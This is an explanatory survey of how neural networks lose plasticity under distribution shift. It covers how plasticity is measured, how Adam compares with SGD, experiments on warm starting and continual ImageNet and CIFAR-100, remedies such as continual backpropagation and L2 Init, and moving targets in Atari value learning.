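# Loss of plasticity in neural networks under distribution shift, and whether Adam makes it worse

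## What loss of plasticity is and how SGD and Adam train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. When training runs for a long time on data that keep changing, the network can lose plasticity, meaning that it learns new things more slowly or less well than it did at the beginning.

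Most networks in use are not trained for long enough to show loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers usually train a network, freeze its weights and release it. When a lot of new data arrives, they tend to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. The problem is harder to avoid in systems that learn by trial and error, because changes in their behaviour change the data they train on.

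An optimiser is the rule that turns measured error into changes to the network's weights. The simplest in common use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam is more elaborate, and Kingma and Ba (2014) recommended it in *Adam* for changing ("non-stationary") objectives, among others. Ten years later, Dohare and colleagues reported that Adam increased the loss of plasticity in their experiments. The two statements could both be right, since much depends on what changes, how abruptly, and how the user has set Adam.

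### Measuring plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets from its current weights within a fixed training budget. It differs from capacity, which is the range of functions the network could represent with some choice of weights. A large network may have high capacity but still be impossible to train from its current weights.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a number:

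P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ\*)], where θ\* = O(θ, ℓ)

Here θ stands for the current weights and ℓ for a loss drawn at random from a family of new tasks. O is the optimiser, run from θ for a fixed number of steps, and θ\* is the weights it reaches. E is the average over many draws of ℓ. The baseline b is the loss of a trivial solution. If the task is to predict numbers, b can be the variance of the targets, which is the error from always predicting their mean. The loss of plasticity between the start of training and step t is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀).

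Suppose the baseline is 1.0 and a fresh network, given its budget of steps on the new targets, reaches a loss of 0.05, so P(θ₀) = 0.95. After long training on something else, the same network with the same budget only reaches 0.40, so P(θₜ) = 0.60. The difference is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, which means that plasticity has fallen. A positive difference would mean that earlier training had made the network better at learning new targets. The baseline cancels out, so its choice does not affect the result. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the other way round, taking the final loss of the trained network minus that of a fresh network on the same task. Their convention gives +0.35 for this example, and a positive result means that plasticity has fallen.

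The new task in such a measurement is called the probe task. Lyle and colleagues interrupted training every 5,000 steps, copied the weights and trained for 2,000 steps on each of 10 random target functions, starting from the copied weights each time. They then resumed training from the original weights. For an input x the target was a + sin(10⁵ · f(x; ω₀)), where f(x; ω₀) is the output of another, randomly initialised network. Multiplying by 100,000 before taking the sine makes the targets of even similar inputs practically unrelated, so the network has to move its predictions in arbitrary directions. The offset a is the trained network's average prediction. Without it, a fresh network, whose outputs start near zero, would start closer to the targets than a trained network whose outputs have drifted upwards.

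Because the budget is fixed, slower learning counts as loss of plasticity. A network that would reach 0.05 after 20,000 steps instead of 2,000 has lost plasticity by this measure, even though it can still learn. The loss of plasticity can also be temporary. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) allows for a network that enters a region where optimisation is slow and later leaves it.

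The same work raises the question of whether to count Adam's running averages, which carry over from one step to the next, as part of the network's state. If the probe inherits them, it tests the weights and the averages together. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, reset the optimiser at the start of every task, so that any decline they found had to come from the weights. Damage that appears only with inherited averages is evidence of a different problem, which is much easier to fix.

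Many studies record how well the network learns each new task as it arrives, without a separate probe. Dohare and colleagues did this with pairs of image classes. This method takes less compute than a separate probe, but as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note, it requires tasks of equal difficulty. Otherwise a hard task late in the sequence looks like a loss of plasticity.

### Two forms of the failure, and a different one

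Loss of plasticity can mean loss of trainability, where the network can no longer reduce its error on new training data, or loss of generalisation, where it fits the new training data but does worse on unseen data than a fresh network would. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) associates loss of trainability with sequences of unrelated tasks, and loss of generalisation with warm-starting, which means continuing from the weights of an earlier round of training.

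A network can stay trainable and still generalise worse. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) compared warm-started networks with fresh ones and found that modern warm-started networks generally stayed trainable but generalised worse. Methods that protect trainability did not necessarily improve generalisation. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the examples, raised accuracy but left a gap between warm-started and fresh networks. A network that cannot fit its training data, however, has little to generalise from. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) also notes that a network may keep updating its weights and still fail to transfer what it gains. The random-target probe can detect only loss of trainability, because random targets contain no pattern that would carry over to unseen inputs.

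The size of the second form depends heavily on the task. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), a four-layer network without regularisation lost only around 10% of test accuracy over 100 handwritten-character tasks, each with the pixels in a new random order. The small language model T5-small did far worse on a sequence of random cipher tasks, where its score for matching the correct text fell to 20% after 50 tasks. The proposed explanation is that the image tasks let the network reuse features it had already learned.

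Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, although both come from training on one task after another. A network trained on task A, then B, then C has forgotten if it now does badly on A, and has lost plasticity if it learns C less well than a fresh network could. Either problem can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. For example, resetting all the weights to random values restores plasticity completely but erases everything the network had learned.

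### What changes during training

Three kinds of distribution shift recur in the experiments. In the first, the inputs change but the task doesn't, as when an experimenter applies the same new shuffle to the pixels of every image. In the second, the labels change but the inputs don't, as when the experimenter gives every image a new random class. In the third, which arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the targets change because the learner itself produces them.

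In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, such as an Atari game, and receives rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function estimates the total reward to expect from a state, or from taking a given action in a state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Both are usually neural networks. To train a value function by temporal-difference learning, one takes a single step in the environment, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and uses as the regression target

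r + γ · Q(s′, a′; θ′)

where Q is the estimated value of action a′ in the next state. So the network learns from its own estimates, and as these change the targets change with them. To steady the process, many algorithms compute the target with older weights θ′, which belong to a target network, a copy of the value network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. Lyle and colleagues refreshed theirs every 1,000 steps in their main experiments. Between refreshes the agent faces something close to an ordinary regression problem, and at each refresh all the targets can move at once. This happens even if the policy and the distribution of inputs stay fixed.

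DQN (deep Q-network) is the classic algorithm of this type. It stores past experience in a replay buffer, trains on random batches from it, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimated value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy directly, using a value function to help, and limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. It uses only recent experience gathered by the current policy, so its inputs shift whenever the policy improves, whereas a replay buffer mixes old and new experience.

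Researchers disagree about which kind of shift causes loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues cite a study that found inactive units even when agents trained on a fixed store of experience, which suggests that moving targets are the cause. They also cite the opposite view, that a change of labels in principle requires new weights only in the last layer, while a change of inputs may force the network to relearn its internal features. Most laboratory tests use abrupt shifts, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider uncommon in practice.

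### From SGD to Adam

These optimisers all start from the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They compute it on a small random batch of examples, commonly 50 to 256 (Ruder, 2016, *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*). In the table, α is the step size, or learning rate, and t counts the steps since training began. u, m and v start at zero, and every operation applies to each weight separately.

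| Optimiser | Update at each step | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | θ ← θ − αg | α chosen for the problem |
| SGD with momentum | u ← μu + αg; then θ ← θ − u | μ = 0.9 |
| RMSProp | v ← ρv + (1 − ρ)g²; then θ ← θ − αg / √(v + ε) | ρ = 0.9, α = 0.001 |
| Adam | m ← β1m + (1 − β1)g; v ← β2v + (1 − β2)g²; m̂ = m / (1 − β1ᵗ); v̂ = v / (1 − β2ᵗ); then θ ← θ − αm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) | α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ |

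SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, using the same step size for all weights. Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one. The steps build up when successive gradients have the same sign, and with a constant gradient and μ = 0.9 they approach ten times the plain SGD step. Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

RMSProp adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Geoffrey Hinton proposed it in an online lecture to fix a problem with an earlier method, Adagrad, which divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum can only grow, so the steps shrink until, as Ruder explains, Adagrad stops learning. This is something like a loss of plasticity, but it comes from the optimiser, whatever the state of the weights. RMSProp replaces the sum with a decaying average, so older gradients count for less.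 Hinton suggested a decay rate of 0.9, while *RMSprop* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, defaults to a decay rate of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01.

Adam's first moment m is a running average of the gradient, much like momentum, and its second moment v is a running average of the squared gradient, as in RMSProp. PyTorch's *Adam* uses the defaults that Kingma and Ba proposed.

The two averages cover very different numbers of steps. In an average with decay rate β, a gradient from k steps ago is multiplied by (1 − β)βᵏ. This factor falls to a little over a third of its starting value after about 1/(1 − β) steps, which at the default settings is about 10 steps for m and about 1,000 for v. So m averages a weight's gradient over roughly the last ten steps, and gradients of opposite sign cancel. The second moment v measures how large the gradient has been over roughly the last thousand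 steps, regardless of sign.

If the data change abruptly, then after 100 steps on the new data, m retains almost nothing of the old data, but 90% of the weight in v is still on gradients from before the change. If the new gradients are much larger than the old ones, Adam divides a large number by a small one and can take oversized steps. A lower β2 shortens this lag. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their language models with β2 = 0.95, which gives v a memory of 20 steps. Results for Adam may therefore not carry over between studies that use different values of β2.

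The terms m̂ and v̂ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the simplest case, a constant gradient b. After t steps, m equals (1 − β1ᵗ)b and v equals (1 − β2ᵗ)b². After the first step, m is 0.1b and v is 0.001b², both far too small. Without the correction, Adam would divide 0.1b by √0.001 · b and take a step of about 3.2α. Dividing m and v by the factors in the table gives exactly b and b², so the step is α. The uncorrected v settles slowly, reaching only 63% of its final value by step 1,000.

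Adam's bias correction depends on the number of steps since training began. By step 10,000 both correction factors are practically 1, so the correction has almost no effect if the data change after that, unless the user resets the optimiser.

Multiplying the loss by 100 makes SGD's steps 100 times as large but leaves Adam's unchanged, because the factor appears in both m̂ and √v̂ and cancels. Kingma and Ba describe α as an approximate upper limit on the change in any one weight per step. They name one exception, a weight whose gradient becomes nonzero after being zero at every earlier step. With the default settings, that weight moves by about 3.2α. When gradients are noisy and m̂ is small compared with √v̂, the steps are smaller than α.

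"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" recommends Adam for changing objectives, but its derivation of the bias correction includes a condition. The corrected v̂ is accurate if the typical size of the gradients stays constant. Otherwise, the error stays small only if the decay rate gives little weight to gradients from the distant past. With β2 = 0.999, the distant past means thousands of steps ago, so this setting suits slow drift better than sudden jumps.

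### What researchers look for inside the network

Since a probe only shows that plasticity has fallen, researchers also track several internal quantities in the hope of finding out why.

The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A dead unit outputs zero on every input. Its gradient is then also zero, so the training loss provides no signal for changing its incoming weights. Dormancy is a looser condition, met when the ratio of a unit's average absolute activity to the average for its layer is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, a unit with an average of 0.01 in a layer with an average of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.02.

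Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs use. Pass n examples through the network and collect the layer's outputs in a matrix, one row per example. With the singular values of that matrix in decreasing order, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, the effective rank is

srank_δ = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

For singular values of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first three make up 99% of the total, so the effective rank is 3. A low effective rank means the network maps different inputs to similar internal patterns, which makes it harder to learn different outputs for them.

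Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights, given by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It limits the usable step size. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, plain gradient descent diverges once α exceeds 2/λ. If sharpness rises during training, a step size that was safe for the fresh network can become too large. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. When the Hessian's condition number is high, a step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the flat ones. As the weights grow, a step of a given length changes them by a smaller proportion, so the effective learning rate falls.

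L2 regularisation, a common remedy, adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights W towards zero. With SGD, this shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. PyTorch's standard Adam adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before computing m and v, then divides by √v̂, so the weights no longer all shrink by the same fraction. AdamW shrinks the weights directly and keeps the penalty out of m and v.

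Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units for each example by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. Lyle and colleagues count it among the most effective protections against loss of plasticity that they tested. Dohare and colleagues, on other networks and tasks, list normalisation among the methods that made loss of plasticity worse.

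None of these internal quantities is an established cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* concludes from earlier tests that no single mechanism explains loss of plasticity.

### Early work

Psychologists studied loss of plasticity in neural networks some two decades before deep-learning researchers did. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, wanted to explain why people recognise words they learned early in life faster than words they learned late. They trained small networks on one set of patterns, then added a second set and kept training on both. The late patterns never became as distinct as the early ones, and Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed this to a gradual reduction in plasticity. Smith, Cottrell and Anderson, in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, found a similar effect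 when they trained a network on all 200 random patterns from the start. The patterns it learned first ended with the lowest error, with a correlation of 0.749. But Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of acquisition effects in word reading and other tasks*, saw little of the effect in reading models whose words followed normal spelling rules, perhaps because the models could use what they had learned from early words to learn late ones. In deep learning, Ash and Adams showed in 2020 that warm-started networks generalise worse, and from 2021 several groups described networks and game-playing agents that gradually became harder to train. Dohare and colleagues brought the problem to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024, and in 2026 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found it in language models with up to 314 million weights, not counting the word-embedding table.

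### Three possible answers on Adam

If Adam causes the loss of plasticity, a network that loses plasticity under Adam should keep it under SGD, all else being equal. If Adam only worsens damage that has other causes, such as growing weights or dying units, the network should also fail under SGD, but later or less badly. If Adam does harm only at some settings, especially of β2 and ε, changing those settings should remove the difference from SGD.

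Dohare and colleagues found that Adam increased loss of plasticity, which fits the first two answers better than the third. This does not rule out the third, because different settings might have removed the effect. Lyle and colleagues support the third answer with a case in which other settings cured Adam's instability, and they also argue that plain gradient descent can drive a network towards weights from which new tasks are harder to learn. The answers may well differ between kinds of network. Any comparison also has to give each optimiser a suitable step size, since α multiplies the raw gradient in SGD and a rescaled one in Adam, and the same value can be too small for one and too large for the other.

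## Image classifiers that lose plasticity without Adam

Image classifiers trained with SGD have got worse in several settings where the data change, which suggests that loss of plasticity doesn't require Adam. The simplest of these settings is warm starting, in which the network receives more data of the same kind.

### Warm starting

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) starts from the example of a social media company that may receive millions of new images a day. Continuing to train yesterday's network should be cheaper than starting again.

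To find out whether this works, Ash and Adams split a set of training images at random into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on all the images. They trained a second, freshly initialised network on all the images from the start. Both networks finished on the same data, so any difference had to come from their weights at the start of the final round of training. They tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network in which some connections skip layers, and a plain three-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out images, with the gap in percentage points.

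| Network and data | SGD, fresh | SGD, warm | Gap | Adam, fresh | Adam, warm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 89.4 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 0.1 |
| Three-layer, CIFAR-10 | 39.0 | 37.4 | 1.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| Three-layer, CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
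| Three-layer, SVHN | 76.5 | 75.4 | 1.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 7.3 |

The warm-started network did worse in every case, although the difference was negligible for ResNet-18 trained with Adam on SVHN. Warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as fresh ones did, so this is a loss of generalisation, not trainability. Warm-starting hardly harmed logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Its loss is convex, so the starting point makes little difference to where training ends.

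The table is good evidence that warm starting does harm under SGD, but poor evidence about whether it does more harm under SGD or Adam. The three-layer network lost more accuracy under Adam on all three datasets. ResNet-18 lost more under SGD on two of them and more under Adam on CIFAR-100, where the loss was about 15% of the fresh network's accuracy with either optimiser. Ash and Adams also used a step size of 0.001 for both optimisers, which was probably too small for SGD, since ResNet-18 reached only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD, compared with 78% with Adam.

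Adam's running averages don't explain the gap either. In another experiment, Ash and Adams trained ResNet-18 with Adam on CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 images at a time and clearing the averages with each addition. The warm-started network still did worse, and the gap widened as the data accumulated.

To see whether better settings could close the gap, Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three step sizes, varying them between the rounds of training. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, so warm starting saved little time. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights they started from, so they had apparently kept little from the first round. Stopping the first round early didn't help much, since a few epochs (passes through the data) on half the images were enough to do damage.

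### Shrink and Perturb

Ash and Adams noticed an imbalance at the start of the second round. The network already fits the old images, so these produce small gradients, while the new images produce much larger ones. Their remedy, Shrink and Perturb, changes every weight once before each new round of training:

θ ← λθ + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small amount of random noise. Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialised network, because different layers need different amounts, and scaled it down. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), which applies the method to training on a fixed dataset, writes the update as λθ + γθ_init and uses λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1.

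Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident without changing its answers much. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the outputs by λ^L, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Suppose a three-layer network of this kind chooses between two classes, and its output for the correct class is higher by 5, which gives that class a probability of 99.3%. With λ = 0.6, the lead falls to 5 × 0.6³ = 1.08 and the probability to about 75%. The error on this image rises from 0.7% to about 25%, so the image again produces a sizeable gradient alongside the new images.

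When images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 with a little noise gave the same accuracy as starting from scratch, in much less time. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than starting from scratch and were still faster. Noise without shrinking did not work as well. With the most noise Ash and Adams tried, accuracy reached 54.4%, close to the 55.2% of a fresh network, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34. Shrinking only the last layer also failed.

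L2 regularisation also shrinks weights, but it did not remove the gap. With moderate penalties, the warm-started ResNet-18 stayed four to five points behind a fresh network with the same penalty. With the strongest penalty, the warm-started network improved to 63.9% and the fresh one to 72.7%, so the gap grew to almost nine points, although these results varied a lot between runs. Ash and Adams found that Shrink and Perturb still helped networks trained with strong L2 regularisation.

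### Continual ImageNet

Basic warm starting changes the data only once, but some of the damage takes far longer to appear. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, preprint) criticises an earlier study for using only ten tasks. That study also added new output units for each task and kept the old ones. Most of the loss of plasticity disappeared when the experimenters removed the old outputs, so it came mainly from interference between outputs.

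Dohare and colleagues therefore built a much longer sequence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to distinguish two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. A task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the image, followed by three fully connected layers. It trained on each task for 250 epochs in batches of 100, or 3,000 updates, and kept its weights when it moved to the next pair. Dohare and colleagues used SGD with a momentum of 0.9 and ran each setting 30 times.

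The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after six million updates, their accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and classifies images by a weighted sum of their pixels. The hidden layers no longer gave any advantage. The preprint reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

The step size affected when the decline began. At 0.1, training diverged after a few tasks. With 0.01, the largest step size shown, the network did best on the first two tasks, then declined and ended below the linear network. With 0.001 and 0.0001, accuracy rose over the early tasks, then fell, but ended slightly above the linear network's. An experimenter who stopped after ten tasks could easily have concluded that earlier training was helping.

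At every change of task, Dohare and colleagues reset to zero the weights leading into the two output units, or heads, which makes the result harder to interpret. This is common practice for sequences of unrelated tasks, but they call it "not ideal for studying plasticity" because it gives the learning system information about when the task changes, which it would not have in many applications. The reset probably makes the result stronger, though, because it removes interference from old outputs. Whatever the network had lost must have been in its earlier layers. The linear network is a steady baseline because it consists only of heads, so it starts afresh on every task and cannot lose plasticity.

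Test accuracy alone does not distinguish loss of trainability from loss of generalisation. Dohare and colleagues attribute the losses in their experiments largely to reduced trainability, and say it is unclear whether the same mechanism could explain loss of generalisation.

### Class-incremental CIFAR-100

The other main classification experiment was closer to normal practice. Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then on ten, and so on until it had all 100. They kept the old images in the training data at every stage, so forgetting was not the issue. The network got five new outputs at each stage and kept its old ones, without any reset. This is much like warm starting 19 times, except that the new data also adds new classes each time.

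Each stage lasted 200 epochs, for a total of 4,000. The optimiser was again SGD with momentum of 0.9, and the step size fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 within each stage. Dohare and colleagues also used batch normalisation, L2 regularisation and random flips, crops and rotations of the images, all of which are standard for this kind of network. To guard against overfitting, they started each new stage from the weights that had performed best on a separate validation set in the previous stage.

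Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling five apart, so accuracy would fall even in a network that stayed fully plastic. Dohare and colleagues therefore compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the incrementally trained network was more accurate, which means that it benefited from its earlier training. After 40 classes its accuracy began to deteriorate, and with all 100 it was 5% below the fresh network. They liken this to the loss from removing an important technique such as batch normalisation. In the incrementally trained network, a growing number of units were active less than 1% of the time, and the effective rank of the last hidden layer fell.

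The decline is much smaller than on Continual ImageNet but perhaps more worrying for practitioners, because the network had most of the standard protections and access to all its old data, and the sequence had only 20 stages.

Adam can't have caused either result, because the classifiers were trained using SGD with momentum, which has no second moment v and so can't take the oversized steps that an out-of-date v can cause in Adam. This rules out the simplest of the three possible answers about Adam, at least for these classifiers. They lost plasticity under SGD, severely on Continual ImageNet, but these results don't show whether Adam would have made the loss worse. Dohare and colleagues saw the same pattern on Continual ImageNet with other optimisers, but their detailed results for both problems are for SGD.

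Another possible explanation is that the tasks change too suddenly. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's blog post, mentions an argument that loss of plasticity is an artefact of hard boundaries between tasks, and that networks may stay plastic if the data drift. Dohare and colleagues trained a tiny network with five hidden units to predict a number from 21 binary inputs, with a lasting change to only one input every 10,000 examples. Under SGD, the error still rose over time with all six types of unit they tried, and with ReLU units it rose to the level of a linear network. Loss of plasticity was usually worse with Adam. The network's small size limits what we can conclude about large classifiers, but the result is evidence against the view that only sudden changes cause loss of plasticity.

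### Continual backpropagation

A freshly initialised network has small, varied weights and few dead units, but training gradually removes these advantages. Ordinary training initialises the weights only once. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which repeatedly reinitialises the few units that the network uses least throughout training.

To find them, it computes a utility u for every hidden unit:

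u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|wₖ|

h is the unit's output, the wₖ are its outgoing weights, and η is a decay rate, which Dohare and colleagues set to 0.99. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its utility decays towards zero. Because u is a running average over roughly the last 100 steps, one unusual example won't give a useful unit a low utility.

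After each ordinary update of the weights, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds 1 to the age of each unit and updates its utility.
2. It counts the mature units, which are those older than a maturity threshold m. It multiplies this number by the replacement rate ρ and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it takes the mature unit with the lowest utility and draws new incoming weights for it from the distribution used at the start of training.
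4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so at first it does not affect the network's output or disturb what the network has learned. But its utility is also zero, so the algorithm would probably replace it again immediately without the maturity threshold, which gives it time to become useful. Dohare and colleagues set the threshold to 100 updates on Continual ImageNet and 1,000 on CIFAR-100.

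Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and ρ was 10⁻⁵, so the total grew by 512 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00512 per update, or one replacement about every 200 updates. With only five classes, that is one every eight epochs. On Continual ImageNet, the best ρ in the preprint was 30 times as high, at 3 × 10⁻⁴. For a layer of 128 units, that is one replacement about every 26 updates, or roughly 115 per task. This is almost as many as the layer has units, although the same few units may be replaced many times.

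On CIFAR-100, continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity altogether, left almost no dead units, and reached a final accuracy of 76.13% on all 100 classes. Shrink and Perturb, which Dohare and colleagues applied at every update instead of once per round, only reduced the loss of plasticity. On Continual ImageNet, the network trained with continual backpropagation was more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first.

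Starting again with a new network for each task would also preserve plasticity. On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation ended only slightly more accurate than a fully reinitialised network, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in ten epochs, while the reinitialised network needed about 125. The older units were evidently still useful for telling the new classes apart.

The choice of which units to replace seems to matter. In the preprint, Dohare and colleagues used a more elaborate utility measure, which excludes the constant part of a unit's output and favours units with small incoming weights, since these can change their behaviour faster. On the small regression problem, it did better than choosing units at random or by the size of their outgoing weights. They acknowledge that the measure is heuristic and leaves out a unit's effect on the whole function the network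 computes.

Replacing whole units may also be too coarse. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025) compares continual backpropagation with a method that resets individual weights. On sequences of digit-recognition tasks, resetting weights worked better when the network had few units per layer or used layer normalisation. The first finding is not surprising, because each unit makes up more of a small layer. Layer normalisation is common in modern networks, so the second finding is more of a limitation for continual backpropagation. Clare Lyle, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the journalist Perri Thaler that "the jury's still out" on whether continual backpropagation will scale, and that it might make larger models unstable on harder tasks.

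### Is randomness necessary?

Dohare and colleagues concluded from their experiments that methods based on gradient descent are not enough for sustained deep learning, which "requires a random, non-gradient component". They also write that only algorithms that keep adding diversity to the network maintain plasticity indefinitely.

Their own results on Continual ImageNet don't fit this well. A network trained with SGD, momentum and L2 regularisation continued to improve over at least 5,000 tasks, so it had not lost its plasticity, although continual backpropagation did better still. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, and as a penalty in the loss it works through the gradient. Results over 5,000 tasks can't establish that L2 regularisation maintains plasticity "indefinitely", but they can't establish it for continual backpropagation either.

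The evidence from CIFAR-100 is more favourable to "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning". The standard system lost plasticity even with L2 regularisation at the best of the three strengths tried. Adding noise reduced the loss of plasticity, and continual backpropagation removed it. In the paper's digit experiments, L2 regularisation also only reduced the problem. The experiments with a simulated walking robot combined continual backpropagation with L2 regularisation, because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings.

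L2 regularisation might fail where noise succeeds because it can leave dead ReLU units dead. A ReLU unit is dead when the weighted sum of its inputs, including its bias, is negative for every example. The training loss then gives it no gradient, so under SGD only the penalty changes its incoming weights. If the penalty also covers the bias, it multiplies the weights and bias by the same factor slightly below 1. The sum gets closer to zero but remains negative, so the unit stays dead unless its inputs change. Random noise can push the sum above zero, and replacing the unit's incoming weights can do so at once.

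But noise is not the only way to achieve this. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, changed the L2 penalty so that it pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀ instead of towards zero:

loss = training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This method is called L2 Init. When the training loss no longer depends on a weight, the penalty gradually returns that weight to its initial value. A dead unit therefore drifts back towards its initial random weights, with which it was probably active. L2 Init also avoids another problem with pulling weights towards zero. The gradient of a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and vice versa, so the unit learns very slowly if both are near zero.

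Kumar and colleagues tested L2 Init, which pulls a network's weights towards their initial values, on five sequences of image tasks. One was a version of Continual ImageNet with ten epochs per task and no class in more than one task. The network got no signal when the task changed. L2 Init prevented loss of plasticity more consistently than the alternatives, which included continual backpropagation, Shrink and Perturb and ordinary L2 regularisation. L2 Init draws random numbers only once, when the network is initialised. They also found that using the fixed initial values was important, as pulling the weights towards a different random set did not work as well.

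So a network may well need some source of variety among its units, but a memory of its initial weights can provide it without new randomness during training. On some problems, small weights alone seem to be enough. Elsewhere in their article, Dohare and colleagues say more cautiously that non-growing weights and sustained variability "may be important", which is closer to what the experiments support.

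Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* that it is still uncertain why random changes help. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues propose a recent explanation based on the curvature of the loss. They found that before a network fails on a new task, most of the useful directions of curvature have already disappeared when training on that task begins, which leaves gradient descent with little useful curvature. If they are right, a method's success depends on whether it preserves those directions, and injecting randomness is only one way to do that.

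## Atari agents and the search for causes inside the network

On Continual ImageNet, the experimenters decided when the task changed. An agent that learns a value function changes its own training targets, even when the game's rules stay the same. Atari games are therefore a natural place to look for loss of plasticity without an artificial sequence of tasks.

### Why the targets move in an unchanging game

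Lyle and colleagues built a small decision problem from CIFAR-10. At each step the agent sees a random image from one of ten classes, chooses one of ten actions, and receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the class. The rules are fixed, and the agent's choices don't affect which images come next, so the distribution of images doesn't change either.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the target network initially outputs zero for every action. The target for the correct action is then 1, and the target for each wrong action is 0. Once the network has fitted these targets, its weights are copied to the target network. The best action in the next state now has a value of 1, so the targets become 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 for the correct action and 0.99 for the others. After the next copy they are 2.97 and 1.97, and they keep rising towards 100 and 99.

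The correct action is always worth 1 more than the others, so the agent could choose perfectly after the first round, but it has to keep raising all its predictions for hundreds of rounds. In the hundredth round, the target for the correct action is still only about 63.

In a real game, the policy also affects which screens the agent sees. When the agent finds a new source of points, the values of all the situations leading up to it rise, and the improved policy takes the agent to screens it has never seen.

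### Agents that get worse at learning

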